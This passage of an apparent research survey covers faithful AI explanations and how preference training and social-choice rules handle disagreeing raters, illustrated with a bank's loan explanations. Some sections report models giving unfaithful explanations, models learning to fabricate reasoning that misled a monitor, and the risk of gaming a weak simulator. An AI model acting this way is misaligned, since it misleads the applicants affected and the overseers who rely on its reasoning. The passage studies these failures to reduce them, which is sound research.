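In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) apply a similar idea to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They add a hint to a question, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and run the model with and without it. A second language model, the simulator, reads the hinted question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts what the model would answer without the hint. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.

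If the simulator's prediction is wrong, the model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning so that it states the hint's influence and the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the faithful reasoning more likely and the unfaithful reasoning less likely. Rewriting was five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone. A trained model may defer to the professor as much as before, because the method rewards it only for making clear that it relied on the hint.

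For planted hints, Hase and Potts scored the simulator by the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers and the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly identified. Training raised this score by 35 points. For general questions, such as the original question with "most" changed to "least" or the same question about a different substance, they used ordinary accuracy, which rose by 2 points.

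The contrast is real but exaggerated, because the two measures respond differently to the same change. Suppose a hint changes 16% of answers. Before training, the simulator correctly identifies 20% of the changed answers and 95% of the unchanged ones, and after training it identifies 80% and 90%. The geometric mean rises 41 points, from 0.44 to 0.85, while accuracy rises only about 5 points, from 83.0% to 88.4%. Even so, a gain of 2 points on general questions is small, and those questions are closer to what a loan applicant needs. The gains also did not carry over from hints in favour of an answer to hints against one.

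Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for causes that nobody had planted. In their pipeline, one language model, the investigator, reads another's responses to real users' prompts and picks out an odd behaviour. It then edits the prompt in several ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. An investigation costs about $1–2, so a bank could run many of them without first suspecting that the postcode affects its model's decisions.

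Karvonen and colleagues used the results to train models with SFT. Some models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. This worked well, including on planted hints and on prompts from a source absent from training. Other models learned to write an open explanation of the behaviour's causes, which is closer to what users want. These explanations helped weak simulators predict the model's behaviour on new cases but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

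A strong simulator can already infer a lot from the conversation alone, so a wrong explanation can hurt its predictions more than a weak simulator's. If developers use a weak simulator to save money, a reward based on its predictions could rise while the explanations become worse for well-informed readers.

A model can also disclose an influence whether or not it was real, as the smaller model, Qwen3 8B, did. Karvonen and colleagues tested it on moral questions where users gave their own opinion first. Before training, it almost never attributed its verdict to the user's opinion. After training, it did so in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in 82% of the cases where it had not, so readers could learn almost nothing from the attribution. A much larger model, with 397 billion parameters, did better, with its accuracy at attributing answers to hints rising from 0.59 to 0.68.

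Ferreira and colleagues suggest giving reward models interpretability tools, which try to describe what the policy is computing. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read a model's internal activations, and none helped Claude Opus 4.8 predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. The tools' outputs usually described both the relevant feature and the behaviour but rarely connected them. One tool's outputs explicitly named the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. Future tools may do better, but for now rerunning the model with a changed input gives more dependable evidence.

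### Whether to reward reasoning text at all

Developers and automated monitors read a model's reasoning to spot behaviour that its final answer may not show. Researchers disagree about whether a reward should ever depend on that reasoning.

The argument against rewarding a model for acceptable reasoning is that it may learn to hide the reasoning that would be penalised. Suppose the loan model reasons that this postcode has a high default rate, refuses the loan, and then gives the applicant explanation C. An auditor who reads the reasoning can see that C is false. But if a reward penalises any mention of postcodes in the reasoning, the easiest way for the model to improve its score is to stop mentioning them. Ferreira and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor checked models' reasoning throughout training, and the models learned to fabricate reasoning that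 misled it.

In line with this argument, the graders that score the company's models do not see the reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). This removes the direct incentive to clean up the reasoning but doesn't make it faithful, and a grader that reads only the final explanation can still prefer C. The same network writes the reasoning and the explanation, so habits it learns in one could spread to the other.

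Hase and Potts's method is the best case for rewarding reasoning. Their reward depends on whether the simulator predicts the model's real answers, so hiding an influential hint lowers the score. This is very different from penalising reasoning that looks bad. But the simulator is still a proxy, and a policy trained hard enough against it might find wording that helps this particular simulator without informing a person. The method's failure on hints against an answer is also a concern, because a monitor that relies on the model's disclosures could miss influences the model never learned to disclose.

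A compromise is to leave the reasoning alone and train a separate explanation that the model writes afterwards. Cheah and colleagues reward only an explanation written after the decision, while Karvonen and colleagues ask for the explanation in a follow-up question and train only on the reply. In a preliminary test with yes/no predictions, Karvonen and colleagues added a KL penalty that kept an 8-billion-parameter model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. The penalty didn't improve the model's predictions, but it would let a developer add this training as a last step with little effect on the model's other behaviour. Cheah and colleagues did not measure how much their training changed the models' decisions, so its side effects are unknown.

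The choice of what the reward model reads also affects RLHF baselines. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, the reward model scored the reasoning and the answer together, so both best-of-n and DPO favoured reasoning that it scored highly. A baseline whose reward model reads only the final explanation would not select for reasoning directly, and could produce a different rate of unfaithful explanations even with the same preference data. Studies that use RLHF or RLAIF as a baseline should therefore report which parts of the response the reward model or AI rater was given.

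## What one score hides when raters disagree

Even if raters could check every explanation, a reward model would still have to combine their opinions. Explanations A and B are both true, so the choice between them depends on the reader. Some applicants want plain words, and others want the technical terms.

Suppose 60% of raters always prefer A and 40% always prefer B. The Bradley–Terry loss is then smallest when σ(r_A − r_B) = 0.6, which gives a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The gap depends only on the overall share of choices, so very different groups of raters can produce the same one.

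| Raters | Choices for A | Fitted gap | Chance that a rater repeats her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 60% | 0.41 | 100% |
| Every rater picks A 60% of the time | 60% | 0.41 | 52% |
| 20% always pick A, 80% have no preference and guess | 60% | 0.41 | 60% |

If the reference model writes A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal policy writes A 98% of the time in all three cases. This does little harm if every rater is unsure, but if the raters are divided, two in five applicants nearly always get the version they like less.

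Real raters seem to be somewhere in between. In a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. Someone who picks her favourite 80% of the time would repeat her choice at that rate (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Removing a few careless raters probably wouldn't solve the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistency varied continuously from rater to rater, with no separate group of bad ones.

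### How often raters disagree, and why

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two public datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so a reward model trained on that release learns nothing from them.

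Zhang and colleagues then sorted small samples of diverging pairs by cause. A pair could have more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |

Most of these causes are differences in what people want, not mistakes by raters. Technical depth is the one that separates A from B. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a request to explain Schrödinger's cat, where the best level of detail depends on how much physics the reader knows.

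Standard reward models barely distinguish pairs that divide raters from pairs that raters agree on. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict helpfulness on a five-point scale. It scored the two responses in a pair an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed, and 1.34 points apart when raters strongly preferred opposite responses. An AI rater also failed to separate the two kinds of pairs, naming a winner for 73.8% of the diverging MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of the agreed ones.

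The result also depends on whom the developers hire. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair in MultiPref. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared the two groups. When the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the groups still picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Across all pairs, the figure ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how ties and split votes count. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs. Three AI raters matched the crowdworkers more often than they matched the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, so AI feedback may favour what non-experts like.

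*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers a much broader group. It collects ratings from 1,500 people, in 75 countries according to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), and links each rating to a profile of the rater. Many of the prompts concern values that people are likely to disagree about. But as Jha points out, only one participant rated each conversation, so PRISM can't show how often two people disagree about the same pair.

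There is little evidence about explanations specifically. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), people rating explanations of recommendations disagreed with each other substantially more than language models did. Labels from AI raters could therefore understate how divided human readers are. Both people and models rated longer explanations higher.

Other studies report high agreement when raters follow detailed criteria. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), three experts reached a κ of 0.71 after a one-hour workshop. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) reports agreement of 0.86 to 0.88 on its own metric. Trained raters can apply the same criteria, but readers may still want different explanations. If a bank taught its raters that plain wording is better, the raters would agree, and their labels would not show that some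 applicants prefer B. A more useful study would have novices and experts compare the same explanations. Jha's figures are only a rough substitute because they come from general chatbot answers.

### A vote instead of an average

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, which instructions she followed and noise in her judgement. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule. Here, a response's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another response, regardless of how strongly she prefers it.

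Suppose raters value the two explanations as follows and always choose the one they value more.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of raters | 1 | 0.9 |
| Value to 40% of raters | 0 | 1 |
| Average value | 0.60 | **0.94** |
| Share of raters who prefer it | **60%** | 40% |

The majority hardly mind which explanation they get, but the minority, who might need the technical details for an appeal, get nothing from A. The reward model still gives A a score 0.41 higher, so training favours A even though its average value is lower.

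A better algorithm could not fix this using the same comparisons. Suppose instead that the majority valued B at only 0.1 and the minority valued A at 0.9. Every rater would make the same choices as before, but A would now average 0.96 and B 0.46. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, comparisons with hidden context are not enough to determine which response has the higher average value. The ranking learned from comparisons does match the ranking by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response. The original example doesn't meet that condition because A divides raters much more than B does.

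With three or more responses, the ranking also depends on which other responses are compared. Suppose the bank adds L, a longer technical explanation. The 60% rank them A, B, L, and the 40% rank them B, L, A.

| Explanation | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to L | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | **0.7** |
| L | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

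B now gets the highest score, although 60% of raters still prefer A to B. The majority could restore A's lead by pretending to prefer L to B, which would cut B's count to 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters can have a reason to misreport their preferences this way.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give every response its own score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write countless responses and is itself updated as developers collect more data. A real reward model therefore tends to rank responses as Borda count would, but may not match it exactly. Average value isn't an ideal target either, because a few people with extreme preferences can dominate it.

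### Reward models that output a distribution

A *distributional reward model* gives each response a spread of possible scores. In the mean-and-variance version, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means differ by 0.5 and both standard deviations are 0.3, the probability is 88%. If both are 1.4, it is 60%. The model can therefore represent a divisive pair without shrinking the gap between the means.

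This spread differs from uncertainty caused by too little training data, which *RewardUQ* (2026) studies. With thousands of labels from a divided population, the members of a reward model ensemble could all predict the gap of 0.41. More data would make that estimate more precise without reducing the disagreement among raters.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried a categorical version, which gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. Two later models use separate scores for attributes such as helpfulness and correctness. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) introduces QRM, which predicts quantiles, such as the score that 5% of ratings fall below. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) introduces URM, which predicts a normal distribution for each attribute. A related flow-based model can represent distributions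 with more complicated shapes.

| Version | What training fits | Training data | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance, Siththaranjan and colleagues | A mean and a variance per response | Pairs | Accuracy on helpfulness 68.4%, against 68.2% for a standard model |
| Categorical, Siththaranjan and colleagues | A probability for each possible score | Pairs | 66.2% on the same test |
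| Mean and variance, Zhang and colleagues | A mean and a variance per response | Every rater's verdict, including ties and strength of preference | Detection of split pairs 0.62, against 0.46 for Bradley–Terry |
| QRM | 19 quantiles for each of 19 attributes, then weights to combine them | Attribute scores, then pairs | RewardBench 91.2, against 90.8 for a similar single-score model |
| URM | A mean and a variance per attribute, then weights to combine them | Attribute scores, then pairs for the weights | RewardBench 92.9, against 92.5 for the model it started from |

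Siththaranjan and colleagues' method detected hidden context when they trained it on a dataset in which half the labels judge helpfulness and half judge harmlessness, with nothing to mark which is which. The text accounted for 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and only 0.53 for the mixture.

Zhang and colleagues tested detection more directly. They measured the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen split pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, their version scored 0.62. A model trained with Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss scored 0.55 and picked the preferred response only 53.3% of the time. Using ties and strength of preference seems to help, but 0.62 is still too low for a bank to rely on the model to find divisive explanations.

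The RewardBench gains are little evidence that QRM and URM capture disagreement among raters, because the benchmark has one correct answer for each pair and can't test whether a predicted spread is accurate. Neither model learned from several raters' separate ratings of the same response. Dorka leaves training on conflicting labels to future work, and the HelpSteer2 release used to train URM contained only combined scores. The spread these models predict mostly reflects how scores vary among responses that the model treats as similar.

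In URM's best version, which scored 92.9, training draws a random score from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the true score. On average, this penalty equals (μ − true score)² + s². For any mean μ, it is smallest when the spread s is zero, so training pushes the model back towards a single score. Another version, trained to fit the distribution of scores, represented uncertainty better but scored 91.7, below the model it started from.

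### Putting the spread into the objective

Predicting a distribution does not change the policy if developers then train the policy on the mean, because it still learns from a single reward. The optimal probability of each response is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(μ(y)/β), which depends on the mean μ(y) but not on the spread s.

We can account for the spread by replacing the mean with a lower quantile. For a normal distribution, the 10th percentile is μ − 1.28s. Here are invented values for the three explanations.

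| Explanation | Mean | Standard deviation | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.28 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.62 |

If A and B are the only options, the reference model writes both equally often, and β = 0.5, training on the mean gives a policy that writes A 60% of the time. Training on the 10th percentile gives one that writes B 80% of the time. The percentile is still one number per response, but it penalises explanations that some raters dislike. Like the ensembles described earlier, it doesn't stop training from favouring C, which ranks first in both columns.

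Siththaranjan and colleagues showed how much this step matters by measuring how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. They used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Reward model | Using the mean or single score | Using the 1st percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | – |
| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 20.3% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 13.4% |

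With the mean, both distributional models did worse than the standard one. Only the lower percentile improved results, and it reduced accuracy on helpfulness by at most two points. These figures measure how the reward models rank answers, not how a trained policy behaves.

Dorka trained two policies, one on the mean of QRM's distribution and one on a reward that gives extra weight to low scores. The second policy had better scores at the low end and about the same average. But both the training reward and the test scores came from QRM, so this is weak evidence that people would find fewer of the responses poor.

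Lou and colleagues penalised responses with high uncertainty during PPO. Without the penalty, GPT-4 preferred the policy to the SFT model 60.2% of the time, and with a suitable penalty the win rate was significantly higher. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that scoring responses by lower quantiles also improved best-of-n, as judged by a separate gold reward model. These results suggest that a large spread is a useful warning that a score may be unreliable. But each study used a single model as the judge, and neither tested whether its method better served readers who disagree.

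### What anonymous comparisons can reveal

Preference datasets often omit who made each choice. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that anonymous two-way choices reveal the average preference for a pair, but not how much of the disagreement is stable or how many raters have no preference. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also proves that, without information about the raters, no method in a broad class that includes maximum likelihood can reliably estimate how much reward gaps vary between users.

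Siththaranjan and colleagues could still detect hidden context because comparing a response with many others gives indirect evidence of it. If explanation A divides raters, their choices will split more evenly than usual when A is compared with much better or much worse explanations. A model with one score per response and fixed noise can't fit that pattern well. But the evidence depends on the assumed shape of the score distribution, and it doesn't show whether raters disagree with each other or individual raters are inconsistent.

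Even under the normal model, the size of the spread remains unknown because, as Fang and colleagues point out, multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. When they trained such a model on pairs alone, it performed about as well as Bradley–Terry.

The proposed remedy is to label individual responses against two fixed thresholds. Suppose a score above 0 means "acceptable" and a score above 1 means "good". If 84% of ratings call an explanation acceptable and 50% call it good, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is about 1. If 98% call it acceptable and 50% call it good, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 0.5.

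In one comparison on MultiPref, adding such labels, generated by a language model, raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7% with Bradley–Terry to 80.4%. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. The Bradley–Terry baseline did not receive the labels, so the gain on RewardBench may come from the extra information rather than from modelling the spread. One AI verdict per response also doesn't record any disagreement between people.

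It would be better to collect more informative human data. Saravanan and colleagues show that asking the same raters twice identifies the stable part of their disagreement, and that letting them abstain shows how many have no preference. A bank could give each rater an anonymous ID, repeat some pairs a few days later and add a "no preference" button. If the repeats showed two stable groups, the bank could offer applicants both A and B. It could also train a separate reward model for each group, or combine the groups' preferences using a max-min or Nash rule.

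## Minorities, cycles and rules for combining raters

Even if the bank knew how every rater ranks every explanation, it would still have to combine those rankings into one policy, and no way of doing so is neutral. Fitting a single reward already means choosing a voting rule, roughly Borda count. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision, offers other rules, and each favours some raters over others.

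### The worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, assume that raters fall into groups with different reward functions and that developers fit one reward to the pooled comparisons. They then ask how much a group loses. Its *alignment gap* is the best value of the training objective that any policy could achieve under the group's own reward, minus the value that the pooled policy achieves. They prove that

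gap ≥ K × ε(1 − w) / β²

where w is the group's share of raters, β is the weight of the KL penalty, and K depends on technical properties of the reward model and the policy. The quantity ε measures how unusual the group's choices are. With two groups, it is the largest difference between their probabilities of making the same choice. The smaller or more unusual a group is, the more it must lose. The exact form of the bound is less dependable than its direction, because the proof sketch squares the mismatch between the rewards, while the published bound leaves ε(1 − w) unsquared.

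The gap equals β × KL(π ‖ π_u), where π is the pooled policy and π_u is the best policy for the group. We can compute it directly in a small case. Suppose the majority picks A over B 90% of the time, the minority picks A 10% of the time, the reference model produces both equally often, and β = 1.

| Training | How often the policy writes A | Majority's gap | Minority's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, minority is 40% of raters | 58% | 0.35 | 0.70 |
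| Single reward, minority is 10% of raters | 82% | 0.03 | 1.44 |
| Max-min, any group sizes | 50% | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The last row shows Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy. Developers choose a number of groups and start with a reward model for each. They assign every rater to the model that best predicts her choices, retrain each model on its own raters' choices, and repeat until the assignments settle. They then train the policy with PPO. Before each update, they find the group that the current policy serves worst, then update the policy to raise that group's reward minus the usual KL penalty. This still leaves both groups with a gap of 0.51 in the table. No single policy could bring both gaps to zero, so part of the loss comes from giving everyone the same policy, and a better reward would not remove it.

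A first test used GPT-2 and film reviews. The more positive text was preferred in 80% of the preference data, and the shorter text in the other 20%. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced positive, short ones. These two preferences are easy to satisfy together, unlike preferences for plain words and for technical terms.

For larger tests, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play 60 raters in two equal groups, and their method sorted them all correctly by its fourth round. A single reward model did badly once one group outnumbered the other. On one dataset, its accuracy for the minority was 70.4% with equal groups but 42.0% at ten to one, which is worse than guessing. The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policies to the starting model, Tulu2-7B, on three datasets. Each cell gives the figure for the first group,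 then the figure for the second, which is the minority at ten to one.

| Training | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Max-min raises the second group's win rate by 10 to 15 points over the ten-to-one baseline. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe the data behind the max-min policy as evenly divided, so the baseline with equal groups is the fairer comparison. Max-min beats that baseline by 2 to 8 points for the second group and 1 to 2 points for the first, on only 50 prompts. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore come from balanced data, which a developer could also use to train a single reward model.

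Max-min also has to compare scores from separately trained reward models, each with its own arbitrary constant. If the minority's model added 5 to every score, the majority would always look worse off, and the policy in the example would write A 90% of the time. Developers need a common scale for the groups, which the comparisons do not provide.

The rule also ignores a group's size, so a tiny group can have something close to a veto. Suppose 99% of applicants value A at 0.9 and the long technical explanation L at 0.2, while 1% value A at 0.1 and L at 0.3. Without a KL penalty, the max-min policy writes A one time in nine. Compared with always writing A, this lowers the value to the 99% from 0.9 to 0.28 and raises the value to the 1% from 0.1 to 0.28. The bank could ignore groups below some minimum size, or guarantee every group a modest minimum value and maximise the average beyond that.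 Either way, someone has to pick the threshold and decide what counts as a group.

### Majorities that form a cycle

Suppose a third of raters rank the explanations A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. These majorities form a *Condorcet cycle*. No score can match them, because it would need r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A. A Bradley–Terry fit gives all three explanations the same score, so RLHF leaves the reference model unchanged. In practice, sampling errors would break the tie, and a small β would magnify their effect.

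Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward with r(y) > r(y′) whenever most raters prefer y to y′ exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. They assume that each rater has a strict ranking and that raters never split evenly between two responses. The result covers every way of assigning scores, so replacing Bradley–Terry with another formula would not help when there is a cycle.

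How often cycles occur depends on the assumptions. With three responses, about 6% of the possible ways to divide raters among the six rankings produce a cycle. With n responses and at least three raters who rank them independently at random, the probability of a cycle somewhere is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), for positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches 1 as n grows. Liu and colleagues extend this result to rankings that favour some responses over others, provided the preference is not too extreme.

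These probabilities come from theory and simulation, and real raters' preferences are less random than the models assume. If applicants differ only in how technical they like an explanation to be, and each likes an explanation less the further it is from her ideal, majority preferences cannot form a cycle. The result also counts a single cycle among thousands of poor responses as a failure, though it would hardly affect the policy. The share of prompts with a cycle among the best few responses would be more informative.

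Cycles do appear in other data. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as votes on which language model was better, and found a cycle in 51 of 57 exam subjects. A rubric that combined its criteria by majority vote could have the same problem. A single AI rater can also produce cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes these to competing preferences within one model, each consistent by itself, and recovers those preferences by fitting a mixture of rankings.

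*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) avoids scores altogether. Developers train a *preference model*, which reads two responses and predicts the probability that a rater prefers the first. Munos (2024), in *NashLLMs*, describes starting with a language model that developers prompt to compare two responses, then training it on human preferences. The policy π has to do as well as it can against its toughest opponent π′:

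max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. In the cycle above, a policy that always wrote A would lose two-thirds of comparisons to one that always wrote C. A policy that writes each explanation a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any opponent. The training algorithm approaches the equilibrium by having the policy compete with a blend of itself and the starting policy. The 2023 paper tests this on summaries of Reddit posts.

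The equilibrium can be surprising when the majorities are unequal. Suppose 40% of raters rank the explanations A, B, C, 20% rank them B, C, A, and 40% rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 80% to 20%, B beats C by 60% to 40%, and C beats A by 60% to 40%. The equilibrium policy writes A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%, although A has the highest Borda count. Only B beats C, and B loses to A by so much that an opponent can rarely risk using it.

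This mixing, which Liu and colleagues present as a way to preserve minority preferences, happens only when no response beats every other by a majority. If 60% of raters prefer A to B and there are no other explanations, the model always writes A at equilibrium, and the 40% who prefer B never get it. Mixing also doesn't match explanations to the people who prefer them. In the symmetric cycle, each applicant has a one-in-three chance of getting her favourite and a one-in-three chance of getting the false explanation C.

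### Near-copies among the responses

Adding more versions of one response to the dataset can change the scores even when raters' preferences stay the same. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 75% prefer C to B. The dataset then gains B′, a light rewording of B that raters like exactly as much.

| Explanation | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count before B′ | Borda count with B′ |
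|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | **0.60** | 0.60 |
| B | 40% | – | 25% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| C | 40% | 75% | – | 0.58 | **0.63** |

The false explanation now has the highest score, because it gets credit for beating B twice. Most raters still prefer A to C.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turn this into a formal requirement. They place responses in a space where similar ones lie close together, and assume that each rater's reward changes gradually across it. They also assume enough comparisons to know the true win rate for every pair. An algorithm is *robust to approximate clones* if, for every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a response within ε of an existing one changes no score by more than δ. They prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit, with a penalty on large scores, fails this requirement.

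The failure matters because a language model usually writes the candidates. If the starting model tends to produce ten versions of B for every version of A, the scores depend on that ratio as well as on the raters' opinions. New rounds of comparisons could make this worse, since a trained policy concentrates on fewer kinds of response.

To solve this, Procaccia and colleagues weight each response by the share of the space closer to it than to any other candidate. Near-copies then divide one share between them. If B and B′ each get half of B's old weight, the weighted averages for A and C return to 0.60 and 0.58, and A is first again.

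To illustrate the problem, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and play three kinds of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard fit, but barely moved the scores under the weighted fit. They say this case is not evidence of how common such copies are in practice, and they suspect that ordinary descriptions of Paris would divide less sharply by topic.

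For explanations, the difficult part is measuring similarity. They used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The false version of A that swaps "postcode" for "income" might have an embedding very close to the original's. A bank that used this method would have to check that its measure distinguishes such pairs.

### How much average benefit can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether preference training at least serves users well on average. Each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1. She picks x over y with probability σ(c × (u(x) − u(y))), where a larger c means that her choices follow her utilities more reliably. (Gölz and colleagues write β for c.) They define

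distortion = highest achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy

and take the worst case over all possible populations, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half of what they could have had. If each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(c/2) × (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c))

Nash learning reaches this limit. Without a constraint on drift, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of it.

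| c | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without a drift constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |

More reliable raters make the guarantee worse, because noise in raters' choices carries information about how strongly they feel. Someone who slightly prefers A will sometimes pick B, while someone who strongly prefers A rarely will. When raters almost always pick the option they prefer, weak and strong preferences look the same.

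A version of Gölz and colleagues' construction shows where the loss comes from. Let c = 5, and suppose 20% of applicants need the technical explanation B for an appeal, so they value B at 1 and A at 0. The other 80% value A at 0.1 and B at 0. The minority nearly always picks B and the majority picks A only 62% of the time, so the overall vote is almost exactly 50–50. But B's average utility is 0.20, while A's is 0.08. If many explanations like A all tie with B, the comparisons don't identify B as the best.

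RLHF can do much worse when a KL constraint applies and the pairs shown to raters differ from what the model writes. Suppose most comparisons involve a popular response that the reference model almost never produces. The scores of two other responses, A and B, then depend mostly on how each does against the popular one. A tiny minority who love B can give it the higher score, even though nearly everyone else gets more from A. Because the constraint rules out the popular response, RLHF then favors B. In such cases, distortion can grow exponentially with c, while Nash learning keeps its original guarantee. DPO has the same weakness in this analysis. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the exponential loss can occur when the pairs come from the reference model itself, so sampling pairs from that model is a sensible precaution.

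All of these figures are worst cases, not estimates of what actual users lose. They also depend on the assumption that one person's utility of 0.5 is comparable with another's.

### Different policies for different people

Many of these conflicts disappear if applicants can receive different explanations. In the case above, giving B to the 20% and A to everyone else would raise average utility from 0.20 to 0.28. But it is difficult to learn which explanation each applicant wants.

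In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend Nash learning to groups that developers name in advance and that may overlap, such as applicants under 30 and applicants who work in finance. Their algorithm keeps a separate distribution over responses for each group. For each user, it mixes the distributions of all the groups she belongs to and updates them all from her one comparison. With enough data, every group gets Gölz and colleagues' best possible guarantee, measured against the best single distribution for that group. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite that the KL limit allows, the guaranteed distortion approaches 1.

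Small groups take more comparisons to learn about. The error shrinks roughly as 1/√(Tp), where T is the total number of comparisons and p is the group's share of users, so a group with 5% of applicants needs ten times as many comparisons overall as one with 50%. Adding groups has a much smaller effect, because the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. With six explanations, choosing pairs that include one the current policy is likely to write reduces the comparisons needed by about two-thirds, compared with random pairs.

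Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" Claude rated the answers while playing 16 personas who differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. The researchers simulated comparisons from the ratings and measured distortion for the worst-served group.

| Policy | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
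|---|---|---|
| Group-conditioned | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, one policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

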